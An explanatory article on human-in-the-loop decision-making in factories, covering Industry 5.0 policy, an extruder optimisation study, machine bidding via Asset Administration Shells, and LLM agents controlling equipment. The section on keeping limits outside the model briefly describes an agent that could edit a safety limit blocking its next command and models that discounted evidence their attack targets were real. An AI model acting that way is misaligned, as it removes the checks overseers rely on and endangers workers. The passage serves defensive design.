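# Human-in-the-loop decisions in factories with autonomous machines and software agents

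## What Industry 5.0 asks for and what keeping people central can mean

In human-in-the-loop manufacturing, people keep a defined role in decisions that machines or software could otherwise make alone, such as how hot to run a machine, which order to produce first and which worker takes which task. Factories increasingly leave the search for answers to software agents, which are programs that observe a situation, choose actions and carry them out through tools. European policy addresses the place of people in such factories under the name Industry 5.0, which the European Commission took up in 2021.

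### One decision at an extruder

One such decision is how to set a machine that makes plant-based meat. In a twin-screw extruder, two screws push protein powder and water through a heated barrel and out through a cooling die, and the strand that comes out may or may not have meat-like fibres. The operator has to choose the temperature of the barrel's last zones, the water feed and the screw speed. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm proposes a combination of these settings, and the operator runs it and judges whether the new sample is better than the previous one, worse or the same. The algorithm uses the answer to pick the next combination.

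The **solution space** is the set of all combinations the algorithm can choose from. The temperature can take 51 values between 110 and 160 °C, the water feed 21 values and the screw speed 15, which makes 16,065 combinations. A sample takes five to ten minutes to produce and about as long to judge, so trying them all would take more than a hundred days of nonstop work. An algorithm that chooses its trials well is therefore useful, and whoever decides what makes a good choice has a good deal of power over the result.

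That decision sets the **objective**, the quantity the search is meant to raise or lower. Erarslan and colleagues used the operator's opinion of overall quality, because operators have to weigh fibre length, toughness and tearing force together. Another plant might choose energy use, cost or physical strain on the operator.

A **hard constraint** is a condition that no accepted solution may break, such as that an extruder must not block. The researchers chose a temperature range that excluded settings with a high risk of blockage, and they told operators to stop any run that seemed about to go wrong. The algorithm then recorded the stopped run as a sample that the operator liked less, so its data did not distinguish a setting that jams the machine from one that makes poor fibres. If the search must never trade a condition away, the designer has to write it explicitly as a hard constraint.

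The operator in this experiment is **in the loop**, meaning that a decision does not take effect until a person has contributed to it or approved it. She enters each setting into the machine herself, and the algorithm cannot continue without her verdict. If the algorithm controlled the heaters, pump and screws directly, a camera judged the fibres, and she had only a stop button, she would be **on the loop**, meaning that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The search would then continue if she walked away, whereas in the current setup it would stop.

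### From Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0

The call to keep people central began as a criticism of Industry 4.0, an earlier programme to connect machines, sensors and software so that factories run themselves more efficiently. Its German backers first presented it to the public at the Hannover trade fair in 2011, according to *The fourth industrial revolution and the term "Industry 5.0"* (2024), a press release from acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering.

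Ten years later, Maija Breque, Lars De Nul and Athanasios Petridis of the European Commission's research directorate argued in *Industry 5.0* (2021) that the programme had drifted. They wrote that Industry 4.0 began with principles of social fairness and sustainability, but its followers then concentrated on using digital technology and AI to make production more efficient and flexible. As a correction, they proposed Industry 5.0, under which industry should serve goals beyond jobs and growth, keep within the planet's limits, withstand shocks and put workers' well-being at the centre of production. They stressed that the idea neither follows Industry 4.0 in time nor replaces it. In 2016, Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, had presented a broader idea called Society 5.0, which covers health care and daily life as well as industry.

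Many of the requests Breque, De Nul and Petridis make on behalf of workers are general. Companies should adapt technology to workers instead of the reverse, and new systems must not take away workers' privacy, autonomy or dignity. Two requests are specific enough to implement. Workers should take a close part in designing and introducing new technology, including robots and AI. Every worker should also be able to get an explanation of an algorithmic decision and report a tool that undermines their dignity. At the extruder, an operator could then ask why the algorithm picked 143 °C, and someone would need to have built a way to answer.

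Industry 5.0 is not binding on factories. The text is a policy brief with a notice that its views are the author's own, and Breque, De Nul and Petridis call Industry 5.0 "an open and evolving concept". The brief draws on workshops held in July 2020 with research organisations and funding agencies. The Commission planned to raise awareness among "social partners", meaning unions and employers' federations, as one of the next steps.

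The European Commission's *ERA Industrial Technologies Roadmap on Human-Centric Research and Innovation* (2024) covers the human part of Industry 5.0. It defines human centricity as a framework that puts people's needs, characteristics, motivation and experience at the centre of how companies design and use technology. Technology should do its job and also improve well-being, skills and working conditions. The definition doesn't set priorities for when these goals conflict, for example when the setting that gives the best output is also the most tiring to run. The hoped-for effects are satisfaction and work-life balance for individuals, productivity and staff retention for companies, and competitiveness and better health for society. According to the roadmap, none of the documents it covers offers a precise definition or a way to measure such effects. It does point to an existing standard,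 ISO 9241-210, which covers the process of designing interactive systems around their users.

The gap becomes obvious when somebody tries to use the idea. Braun and Angione (2024), in *Testing and validation of the prototype Industry 5.0 Learning and Assessment Tool*, tested a Commission questionnaire on 160 people across 20 EU countries. Of its 119 questions, 52 are on human-centricity. One that interviewees often needed explained was whether they "somehow preserve the cognitive dimension of work and autonomy in cognitive tasks", which is close to the central issue. Some interviewees wanted the human-centric part to be more precise, and some said it lacked health and safety. Braun and Angione found their interviewees through their own connections, so they were probably friendlier to the subject than the average plant manager.

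Many researchers also hold that autonomy has no clear definition for a production system, according to *Industry 5.0 use cases development framework* (2024), a research paper on technology and workers' decisions. The paper lists the parts of a job that a worker may or may not control, including method, pace, procedures, scheduling, criteria, goals and hours. The extruder operator, for example, controls the criteria, since she decides what good fibres are, while the algorithm sets the order of the trials. A designer can fill in such a list for any system, which makes it more useful than a definition or an instruction to "preserve autonomy".

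### Three things that "central" can mean

Much of the vagueness comes from mixing three different ideas, though a system can easily deliver one without the other two. Workers' well-being can be an objective of the search, like cost or energy use. People's preferences can guide the search, as the operator's comparisons do at the extruder. Or people can hold the authority to decide, including the power to refuse. The Commission's roadmap covers all three, mentioning workers' well-being, their perspectives, and their "autonomy and control".

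In the extruder study, operators' preferences influenced the search so strongly that three operators using the same algorithm and protein mix ended with three different settings. But those preferences concerned only the product. The algorithm received no information about how hot, loud or tiring the operators found the work, so it would have recommended settings that made the work miserable if they produced good fibres. The operators also had little authority. They followed the algorithm's recommendations, could stop a run that threatened the machine, and could look for better settings by their own methods only after the thirtieth sample.

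Now suppose the owner gives the operator a heart-rate sensor and lets the algorithm control the machine directly, choosing whatever settings keep her physical strain low. The objective has become her well-being, but she makes no decisions, and her opinions of the fibres and of what makes a shift bearable no longer count.

Or suppose that the algorithm minimises electricity use and that no setting takes effect until the operator approves it. She can refuse any proposal, but the proposals don't take account of her comfort or her judgement of the product, and neither will the next one after she refuses. A company could describe any of these three machines as human-centric and quote the Commission in support.

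### Three reasons for keeping a person in the decision

It also matters why the person is there, because different reasons call for different evidence.

One reason to keep people central is that the results may be better. The operator may notice a gumminess that no sensor on the machine picks up, or know that this batch of pea protein behaves oddly. A factory can test this by running the process with and without the person and comparing the output. If the person adds nothing, this reason no longer applies. It may also stop applying over time, since a machine that needs help this year may not need it next year.

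The comparison can be hard to set up. At the extruder, the objective was each operator's own opinion, so there was no independent score for judging an arrangement without the operator. A tester would have to bring in an outside judge, such as a trained tasting panel. Few such tests exist. *Industry 5.0 use cases development framework* reports that most research on Industry 5.0 consists of literature reviews, interviews, simulations and case studies. It cites a 2022 count of only 192 experiment-based publications in operations management, most of them from outside real workplaces.

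Accountability is a separate reason to keep people central. When a batch makes customers ill or a blocked barrel injures somebody, a customer, an inspector or a court will want a person or a company that can answer for the setting. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, warn that agents working with little oversight can shift authority within an organisation, and that technical solutions alone cannot settle the resulting questions of accountability. A performance test does not settle them either, because an algorithm may choose better settings than any operator and still leave open who answers for a bad one. A signature creates little accountability if the person who signs has ten seconds and no information, so the design of the approval matters as well as whether there is one.

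The remaining reason is that workers have a right to a say over their work. That right doesn't depend on people outperforming machines, just as the right to vote doesn't depend on voters picking the most efficient government. It also applies to different decisions, which are made earlier. An operator who approves every temperature may have had no say in whether the company bought the algorithm, what it records about her or how many extruders she must now watch. Workers usually influence those decisions together, through unions or works councils.

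People in this debate often shift from one reason for keeping people central to another, usually towards better results because managers like that reason. This is risky because if workers are given a say on the ground that it raises output, the justification is lost when it does not.

### A new programme or a new label

Two German bodies that promote Industry 4.0, the Research Council Industrie 4.0 and Platform Industrie 4.0, criticise the term Industry 5.0 as "neither necessary nor helpful" in *The fourth industrial revolution and "Industry 5.0"*. They accept its content but object that human-centricity and benefit to society were among the main goals of Industry 4.0 from the outset, and that "4.0" refers to a fourth industrial revolution, still under way, and not to a version number. They fear that the new name will unsettle companies that are only now getting to grips with the old one.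 In acatech's press release, Harald Schöning of Software AG, the council's spokesperson for industry, says small and medium-sized firms are already confused.

These bodies have a stake in the name "Industrie 4.0". Henning Kagermann and Wolfgang Wahlster, two of the three people who coined it, appear in the photograph published with the release. A Forrester analyst with less at stake holds a similar view. He told Computer Weekly that he sees no real technological advance behind Industry 5.0 and thinks the good Industry 4.0 projects were already sustainable and human-centric.

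Supporters can grant much of this. Breque, De Nul and Petridis agree that the original Industry 4.0 had social aims, and they claim a new purpose for Industry 5.0, not new machinery. So the dispute is mostly about whether those social aims survived in practice between 2011 and 2021. Warhurst (2024), in a presentation for the EU's vocational training agency, gives some support to both sides. He traces the human-centric idea to Germany's labour ministry, which in 2017 argued against a future centred on technology. The idea is therefore older than the Commission's label, but the ministry would hardly have made that argument if Industry 4.0 had clearly been putting people first. Warhurst adds that Industry 5.0 still depends on improving efficiency, now with gains for workers as well as companies.

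Supporters in industry present human-centricity as a way to improve efficiency. *Human-Centric Manufacturing* (2026), from EFFRA, the European association for manufacturing research, describes it as "a strategic lever for competitiveness, resilience, and long-term sustainability". This argument justifies human-centricity by its results, so it can be tested by whether those results occur.

industriAll Europe, the federation of European industrial unions, supports Industry 5.0 because it finds the rest of EU industrial policy short on social content, but its support has always been wary. In its first reaction, *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0* (2024), it said the idea was "at risk of remaining an academic concept" unless company governance changed. Three months later, in *Industry 5.0: Why should workers care?* (2024), it demanded a "human-in-command" principle behind every use of digital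 technology at work. It also warned of closer surveillance, workers who merely follow instructions from a screen, and wellness schemes that serve as "window dressing" for low pay and insecure jobs.

Its remedies mostly concern the authority workers have before a system arrives. Under them, workers' representatives would get timely information, a part in shaping the new system, and the time and outside experts to assess it properly. An operator's stop button would provide almost none of this. For someone designing or judging a system, the union's complaint matters more than the dispute over the name, because it shows how a factory could adopt the vocabulary of Industry 5.0 without changing who decides.

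### Where the programme stands in 2026

Industry 5.0 is still active in 2026, on a fairly small scale. The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* web page describes a Community of Practice, a network of companies, researchers, public authorities and unions that began work in November 2023 and now has more than 350 members. Over 120 of them met in Brussels on 20 March 2026. The assessment tool that Braun and Angione tried out in 2024 was shown there, still as a prototype. A pilot study of possible indicators has appeared, covering only the car industry and energy-intensive industries. The only funding listed on the page pays independent experts to monitor industrial research projects, and they may also advise on Industry 5.0 and other subjects. Research money also reaches the field by other routes, such as a 2025 Commission call that cites both Industry 5.0 and the 2024 roadmap.

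The focus on people also appears outside the Industry 5.0 programme. EIT Manufacturing's *Industrial Innovation Report 2026* (2026), from an EU-backed innovation network, includes safe, human-centric work environments among its ten priorities for European manufacturing.

Binding obligations have to come from elsewhere, and the unions see gaps in them. industriAll Europe points out that the EU's first rules on algorithmic management, meaning software that directs or assesses workers, apply only to platform work such as food delivery, and it wants rules for all sectors. A new EU Machinery Regulation applies from 2027, with requirements covering autonomous systems and people working alongside machines. But industriAll Europe objects to the removal of machinery legislation from the AI Act's automatic high-risk category, because it fears that some systems with a large effect on workers will escape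 stricter oversight.

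## How autonomous machines and software agents plan production

At the extruder, an algorithm chose the settings and a person entered them into the machine. An **autonomous industrial asset** does both. It is a machine, robot or production line, with its controlling software, that can choose its own actions to reach a goal somebody has given it. Such a milling machine could receive a request for a part, check whether it can make the part, send an offer and start cutting if the offer wins. To do this, it needs a description of its abilities that other machines can read, a shared format for messages, a method for choosing among plans and a connection to its own controls.

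### From a description to a finished product

One standard form for the description is the **Asset Administration Shell**, a structured collection of data about a single machine or product over its whole life. The Industrial Digital Twin Association, an industry body in Germany, publishes the specification. As Dietrich, Lechler and Verl (2026) explain in *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications*, a shell can be a passive file, or it can run on a server and exchange data with its machine. A "proactive" shell also negotiates with other shells and controls its machine. Standards bodies have so far concentrated on the data, and proactive shells are still mostly a subject of research.

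The data in a shell is divided into submodels, each covering one subject. A submodel published in 2026 covers capabilities, which are functions such as milling or engraving, along with properties such as cost and quality and the constraints on them. Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues used it in *Decentralized Multi-Stage Service Negotiation in Value Networks with Proactive AAS* (2026) to mark some properties as public and others as private, so a supplier can quote a price without revealing its manufacturing cost.

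Someone has to fill in all these fields, usually from data sheets and manuals. Xia (2026) tested large language models on this work, using the documents of 20 industrial components, and reports in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* that between 62% and 79% of the entries were usable without correction, depending on the model. Those models are no longer current, but the entries still need checking, because a wrong payload or speed in the shell carries over into every plan that relies on it.

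Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues set up the rest of the sequence on a university testbed for a small multi-key tool. A warehouse, a milling firm, an engraver and an assembler each had a shell, and so did each product. Production runs like this:

1. The product's shell contains the services it needs and the order in which they have to happen. Its software picks out the ones that can start now.
2. The software broadcasts a request for each of these services. The messages follow VDI/VDE 2193, a German engineering guideline that sets the vocabulary, the structure of messages and a bidding procedure.
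3. Each supplier's software checks whether it has the right capability, whether the request meets its constraints and whether it has free capacity. If so, it reserves the capacity and sends a binding offer.
4. The product's software collects offers until a deadline, discards those that break its own constraints, orders from the best of the rest and rejects the others.
5. The winner's software starts the job on the machine's controller and records production data in the machine's shell.
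6. The results go back to the product's shell, which marks the service as done. That frees the next service, and the cycle starts again.

The test runs replaced the work on each machine with a fixed waiting time, so they evaluated the negotiation but not the quality of the parts.

A plant would also want a trial before step 5. It can run one on a **digital twin**, a computer model of a machine or plant that live data keeps up to date, where engineers or agents can try out an action. Xia built a version of such a trial for mixing materials in a container. One language-model agent reads a snapshot of the simulated container, another suggests why the mixture is uneven, and a third changes the order of the inputs or the mixing intensity. The simulator then produces the next snapshot. The demonstration showed that the loop works but did not measure how good the chosen settings were. Xia warns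 that the agents reason over text and do not calculate an optimum, so if the simulation leaves something out, they can choose settings that look sensible but are physically wrong. A trial on the twin can therefore eliminate bad plans, but a plan that passes still needs a test on the real machine.

### Two machines bid for one order

Step 4 is where a machine wins the order, and the word "best" hides a decision. Suppose that two machines can make the same part. Machine A offers to do it in 5 hours with 60 kWh of electricity, and machine B in 7 hours with 35 kWh. The software gives the order to the machine with the lowest value of

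hours + λ × kWh

where λ (lambda) is a weight that says how much a kilowatt-hour counts compared with an hour.

| λ | Machine A | Machine B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.00 | 8.75 | A |
| 0.08 | 9.80 | 9.80 | tie |
| 0.10 | 11.00 | 10.50 | B |

The software switches to machine B when λ rises above 0.08, the point where 5 + 60λ equals 7 + 35λ. Machine B takes two hours longer but saves 25 kWh, so at that point each kilowatt-hour saved offsets 0.08 hours, or just under five minutes, of extra time.

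If electricity costs €0.20 per kWh, setting λ to 0.08 means valuing an hour of machine time at €2.50. A plant that values its machine hours more highly and counts only money would give this order to A. B would get it there only if somebody had decided that saving energy matters beyond its price.

Whoever sets λ makes that decision in advance, for this order and every later one, and nobody asks a planner when the order goes out. The energy manager may have set it, but if the plant never changed the default value, an engineer at the software supplier did, perhaps without knowing there was a decision to make. Factors missing from the formula don't affect the award, even if machine B needs a worker to lift heavy blanks by hand and A doesn't.

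Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues use the same kind of rule. The product's software multiplies the cost figures in each offer by weights and chooses the offer with the lowest total. The weights are a private property in the product's shell, so the bidders have no access to them. Someone judging such a system should find out who can edit the weights and whether the machine operators can read them. A planner can also rerun last month's orders with several values of λ and count how many would have gone to a different machine. If hardly any would, the choice of λ matters little for orders like those.

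Suppliers' software also follows rules. In one setting, it answered requests in the order they arrived. In another, it waited and offered the supplier's capacity to the requests whose quality level was closest to the supplier's own. The second rule cut the time for five products from 548 to 488 seconds. It is also based on the assumption that a customer prefers a close match to something better than requested, which may be true for a key tool but not for a brake part.

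Bidding becomes harder to follow as it grows. In the February 2026 analysis, Dietrich and colleagues simulated up to 256 suppliers and 512 requests. The largest runs took up to 360 seconds. Without queues and repeated rounds, about 30 seconds would have been enough. The delay probably came partly from many requests competing for the same cheap suppliers while others waited, but starting so much software at once also slowed the runs. Nobody could approve 512 awards one by one in six minutes, so at that pace people can influence the outcome only through the weights and constraints. The simulated jobs lasted only about 20 seconds each, however. In a workshop that awards a dozen long jobs a day, a planner could easily review every one.

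### Agents built on language models

Bidding works only if everyone has agreed beforehand on what each service and property means. Agents built on large language models are meant to handle requests that nobody has modelled in advance. Such an agent receives a prompt that describes its role, the task, the current state of the plant, the commands it may use and the format of the answer. Ordinary software then turns the answer into a command.

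Xia arranged these agents in two levels on a laboratory production system with modules for transport, production, testing and storage. A user types a task in plain language. The manager agent turns it into a sequence of skills, such as transporting a workpiece, and assigns each skill to a module. The module's operator agent then breaks the skill down into single actions, such as moving a robot arm. The digital twin connects the agents to the equipment by supplying descriptions of the modules and passing commands to the controllers.

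In 44 of 50 test tasks (88%), the plans ran without error and achieved the goal. The tests used real but small equipment and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022. Newer models would probably do better. Xia concludes that people still need to oversee the system, and people monitored the experiments throughout.

A plan written in advance does not change when a sensor fails partway through. In a second version, Xia used software to translate raw signals into short event messages, such as a notice that a workpiece has reached a certain holder. Each agent receives the events relevant to its role and responds with the next command. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the correct command in 81 of 100 test cases. It got all the routine cases right but only 41% of the unusual ones, such as missing parts and sensor failures.

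In one of these tests, a conveyor failed to move forward, and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The agent instead ordered the conveyor to run in reverse, explaining that this might clear a jam. Human raters gave this explanation three points out of five, so it was reasonable enough even though the action was wrong.

Further training on examples from the same production system raised GPT-4o to 100% and three of the four open models to between 95% and 97%, but the fourth reached only 45%. These results cover a known set of situations. Xia notes that such training changes a model's behaviour on every input, including untested ones, and advises it only where engineers know what inputs to expect.

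Agents can also set up the digital twin. Liu, Xu and Polzer (2026), in *Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing*, used them to do this for a cell with two industrial robots, two conveyors and an overhead camera. An image-recognition model identifies the equipment, and agents running on GPT-5.1 read the manuals and connect the twin to live machine data. Set-up took two hours on average, while the researchers estimate that a skilled engineer would need several weeks. The agents can also send commands to the machines, for example to change a robot's feed rate. The reported measurements cover image recognition and set-up time, but not how well the agents control the cell.

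General models also control robots. Parada (2026) introduced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind's model for turning images and instructions into movement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

A survey from October 2026 names five obstacles to using general-purpose agents in factories. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, argue that these agents:

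- lack knowledge of industrial processes and have trouble combining sensor data, images and drawings;
- give answers that vary by chance, which a factory tolerates badly because an error can damage equipment;
- coordinate poorly when they have different goals or data;
- lose track of long tasks in which each step depends on the physical result of the one before;
- adapt slowly when machines, materials or operating conditions change.

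The survey ran no tests, so its list is a considered judgement. The reliability problem matches Xia's results on unusual cases, where the untrained model did worst. Further training closed that gap in the laboratory, but it required examples of the faults, and a plant has few examples of its rarest faults. Liu and colleagues are working on the last obstacle with a method meant for cells whose layout changes often.

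### Where a person can enter

A person can influence a system of this kind at five points. The table applies them to the order for machines A and B.

| Point of entry | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and weights | Chooses the objectives and how much each one counts | Sets λ, or adds physical strain to the formula |
| Constraints | Rules out options, however good their score | Bars jobs above 50 kWh in peak hours, which excludes A |
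| Approval of a plan | Accepts, changes or refuses a proposal before it takes effect | Compares both offers and releases the order |
| Interruption | Stops a job that is already running | Halts B when the cutting tool begins to vibrate |
| Review afterwards | Compares results with the plan and changes the settings | Finds that B's jobs often take nine hours and corrects its offers |

A change to λ affects thousands of orders, while a refused plan affects one. A plant that wants workers to have real influence over an automated line should therefore involve them in setting the weights, and not only let them accept or stop plans at the end. Approval lets a person see the actual case, including things that no formula covers, but it takes time, so a plant has to choose which decisions need it. A person who approves decisions is said to be "in the loop", and one who can interrupt the system is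 "on the loop".

Whether a person can interrupt a machine in time depends on the process. A person can stop a seven-hour milling job in time to save most of the material, but a command that briefly reverses a conveyor finishes before anyone has read it. Stopping can also do harm, for instance when material hardens inside a heated machine, so the designer has to define a safe state for the machine to stop in.

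Ren and colleagues sort industrial agents into five levels of capability, and people's role changes at each level. A first-level agent looks up information and does calculations, while people set the task and make the final decisions. A second-level agent completes defined tasks by itself, and people take over when something falls outside them. A third-level agent handles a whole field, such as fault diagnosis or production scheduling, but people generally confirm safety-critical steps. At the fourth level, agents coordinate several processes, and people supervise high-risk operations and major failures. At the fifth, agents improve their own strategies within limits that people control. A supplier's claim that its product has "human oversight" therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the level, since the phrase could describe someone who makes every decision or someone who hears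 only about breakdowns.

An agent can also request help from a person. In the cell built by Liu and colleagues, the software does this when its image recognition is uncertain, for example because one machine hides another, and stores the correction for next time. This uses people's time well, but it catches only low-confidence errors, so nobody is alerted if the software confidently mistakes one robot for another.

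A plan can also include people as resources without letting them decide anything, and this is easy to mistake for influence. In Xia's model, human workers are one of three kinds of resource, alongside robots and software, and the system can call on them for steps it cannot automate. Mentzas, Hribernik and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial for the Research topic*, describe a similar project called MAS4AI, which represents workers' characteristics as submodels of the Asset Administration Shell so that its software can divide tasks between people and machines. This could benefit a worker if, for example, the data includes a lifting limit and the planner treats it as a constraint.

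### Why the limits belong outside the model

The simplest way to enforce the constraints in the table is to write them into the agent's instructions, for example "never heat the barrel above 160 °C". That sentence is part of a language model's input, like the task and the sensor readings, so it makes a violation less likely without ruling it out. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any proposed temperature above 160 °C, and they give the same result every time.

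Ren and colleagues therefore propose a separate verification system between the agent and the equipment. It checks whether a proposed action has the right format, lies within the permitted range, suits the machine's current state, follows the order of the process and is consistent with the physics. If these checks are not enough, it can run a simulation. It returns failed proposals for revision or passes them to a person. Actions that need human authorisation wait until the approval is on record, and the system keeps the proposal and the evidence for later inspection. The agent's commands also remain subject to the machine's own interlocks, such as a switch that stops a press when its guard is open.

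Separate checks also help when the agent's own reasoning causes the error. The agent at the conveyor had a plausible reason for the wrong command, and the same model may repeat that reason when asked to check its own work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found that some of Anthropic's models, told that they were working in a simulation, discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In a factory, the same agent may work on the digital twin in the morning and on the real line in the afternoon, so the network connection and access rights should decide whether a command reaches the motors, not the agent's own account of where it is.

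Maintenance is a more ordinary reason to keep the rules in a separate program. Companies replace language models often, and each replacement or round of training can change how an agent behaves. The separate rules stay the same, and engineers can test them without running the model. Xia's prototypes had some of this protection because the agents could act only through a set of defined commands. The thesis lists fuller checks, which would combine simulation with formal tests of each command, as future work.

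If the rules in checking software are too strict, they block the unusual solutions the plant wanted an agent to find. Somebody also has to update the rules whenever the line changes, and they cover only what somebody thought to write down. For example, a combination of temperature, water and screw speed can block an extruder even when each value is acceptable, and a program that tests the three separately would let it through.

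The check also depends on accurate data. If an agent misreads a manual and records a robot's maximum load as too high in the digital twin, checking software that takes the limit from the same twin will approve a load the robot cannot carry. A person should therefore confirm the safety limits before the software uses them, even where agents have filled in everything else. An agent with permission to edit the limits could also change one that would have blocked its next command, so only named people should have that permission, and the system should log each change they make.

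## Deciding which decisions need a person

An automated line makes thousands of decisions in a shift, and the plant has to choose which of them wait for a person. People cannot review them all, because some must be made within milliseconds and reviewing the rest would take longer than the shift. A single decision also involves several jobs, so the plant can divide it between a person and a machine instead of automating all or none of it.

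### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task such as changing a machine setting into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table compares the extruder study, where an algorithm picked the settings for plant-based meat, with a camera that inspects welds.

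| Stage | Extruder study | Weld inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Operator examines the sample | Camera photographs the weld |
| Analysing it | Operator compares it with the last sample | Software marks likely defects |
| Choosing | Algorithm picks the next settings | Inspector decides whether to scrap the part |
| Acting | Operator enters the settings | Inspector removes the part |

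A supplier could sell both as human-in-the-loop systems, but only the inspector does the choosing. The extruder operator supplies the senses and the hands.

For the choosing stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
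5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for that.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in a factory, because it changes what happens when nobody answers. If the operator is at lunch, the plan waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The operator is therefore in the loop at levels 1 to 5. At levels 6 and 7 she is on the loop, provided she can still step in before the damage occurs. From level 8 upwards, she may not know that the system has acted.

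Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design first by its effect on the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. They then considered the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. This order is easy to forget because suppliers measure reliability, while skill loss is rarely measured.

The scale works better as a checklist than as a theory of how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague David Kaber that such models may not describe operators in complex systems, so predictions may not match observations. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. A designer can use the levels to write down who does what, but not to predict whether an operator at level 4 will stay alert.

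### Four tests

Once the designer has split a decision into its stages, four questions help to settle how much of the choosing a machine should do.

The designer should check whether a person would have enough time to make the decision. The available time runs from when the information exists to when the action has to start, and within it the person has to notice, understand and respond while busy with something else. If it is too short, people can only decide beforehand, by setting limits and weights.

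Whether a decision needs a person depends partly on how much harm an error could do, both in the worst plausible case and through repetition. If the bidding software gives energy the wrong weight, the error costs a few euros on one order but a great deal over a year.

Whether a decision needs a person depends partly on how long it would take to reverse and what effects would remain afterwards. For example, pressing a stop button doesn't undo a bond once the glue has set.

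If a person knows something the machine does not and can write it down, such as a lifting limit or a warning about this week's pea protein, the plant should enter it once as data or as a constraint so that she does not have to approve every case. If she cannot write it down, as with the feel of a fibre, the system has to ask her each time.

The answers lead to different arrangements:

- If the decision is too fast for a person, the machine acts within limits that people set earlier.
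- If there is time, and an error would be costly and permanent, the decision waits for approval.
- If an error would be costly but a person can reverse it in time, the machine acts while she watches.
- If errors are cheap and easy to reverse, the machine acts and somebody checks a sample later.

When a decision is fast, costly and permanent, a person can neither approve it nor stop it in time, so the plant has to block the dangerous option with an interlock or slow the process down.

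These tests cover only one reason for keeping a person, which is to get better results. They don't settle who is responsible for a bad batch or whether workers have a right to a say. A decision about somebody's own work can still belong with people even if it passes every test for automation.

### Five decisions, sorted

| Decision | Time available | Cost of an error | Can somebody undo it? | What a person may know | Arrangement |
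|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the current in a motor | About a millisecond | Tiny | Yes, with the next correction | Nothing useful at that speed | Machine acts within fixed limits |
| Try the next settings on the extruder | Minutes | A spoiled sample, or a blocked barrel | Sample yes, blockage only with hours of work | How the fibres feel | Algorithm proposes, operator approves and judges |
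| Give an order to milling machine A or B | Minutes to hours | Some money, perhaps a late delivery | Yes, until cutting starts | That B's spindle has sounded odd since Monday | Software awards, planner can veto until the start |
| Put a worker on the heavy-lifting station | Until the shift begins | Strain or injury | The assignment yes, the injury no | That her shoulder hurts | Software suggests, worker and supervisor decide |
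| Raise a safety limit | Days | Injury or death | The limit yes, the injury no | Why somebody set the limit there | Named safety engineer decides after a risk assessment |

Controllers have adjusted motor currents for decades without calls for a person to approve each change. Instead, an engineer decides the range within which the controller can adjust them.

The extruder row shows that one kind of decision can need two arrangements. In the middle of the tested temperature range, the worst result is ten wasted minutes, so the algorithm could go ahead unless the operator objects. Near the settings that risk a blockage, it should wait for her approval. Sorting decisions by region of the solution space as well as by type saves her attention for the riskier settings.

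Software can make individual awards to A or B because little is at stake in each one. People should set the weight λ, because a badly chosen value rarely causes an obvious mistake in any single award.

For the safety limit, the machine can still do most of the data gathering and analysis, such as counting how often the line came close to the limit, but it should have no part in choosing the new value.

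### More proposals than minutes

Even a well-sorted list of decisions can overwhelm the person reviewing it. Suppose an agent produces 300 proposals a shift and a proper review takes 3 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 900 minutes, but an eight-hour shift has only 480. If the plant reserves a quarter of one operator's shift for review, or 120 minutes, she can review 40 proposals, and the plant has to decide what happens to the other 260.

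If a plant still puts all 300 decisions on her screen, she has 24 seconds for each, and its approval log will look perfect even though she has reviewed almost nothing.

Picking the 40 at random is simple and fair, but it misses most errors. If 6 of the 300 proposals are bad, she will see 0.8 of them on average, and in about 42% of shifts she will see none.

Ranking proposals by expected loss usually works better. For each proposal, the software estimates the probability *p* that it is wrong and the cost *C* if it is, then sends the reviewer the 40 with the highest *p* × *C*. A job with a 1% chance of ruining a €20,000 mould has an expected loss of €200, while a job with a 30% chance of wasting €100 of material has an expected loss of €30, so the mould job ranks higher even though that proposal is probably fine.

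The same quantities show when a review is worth its cost at all:

*p* × *d* × *C* > cost of the review

Here *d* is the probability that the reviewer catches an error. If her time costs €42 an hour, a 3-minute review costs €2.10. If 2% of proposals are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, the review saves money only when an error costs more than about €130. When errors cost less than that, the plant would do better to improve the agent or tighten its constraints.

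If *p* comes from the agent's own confidence, ranking will miss its confident mistakes. To guard against this, the plant can fill 30 places by rank and draw the other 10 at random from the remaining proposals, which gives 200 random checks over 20 shifts. If the reviewer finds no errors in those 200, the true error rate among the proposals she doesn't see is probably below 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of checks. If she finds several, the ranking isn't working. This only holds if she checks each proposal carefully, and people who see one correct proposal after another tend to stop doing so (automation bias).

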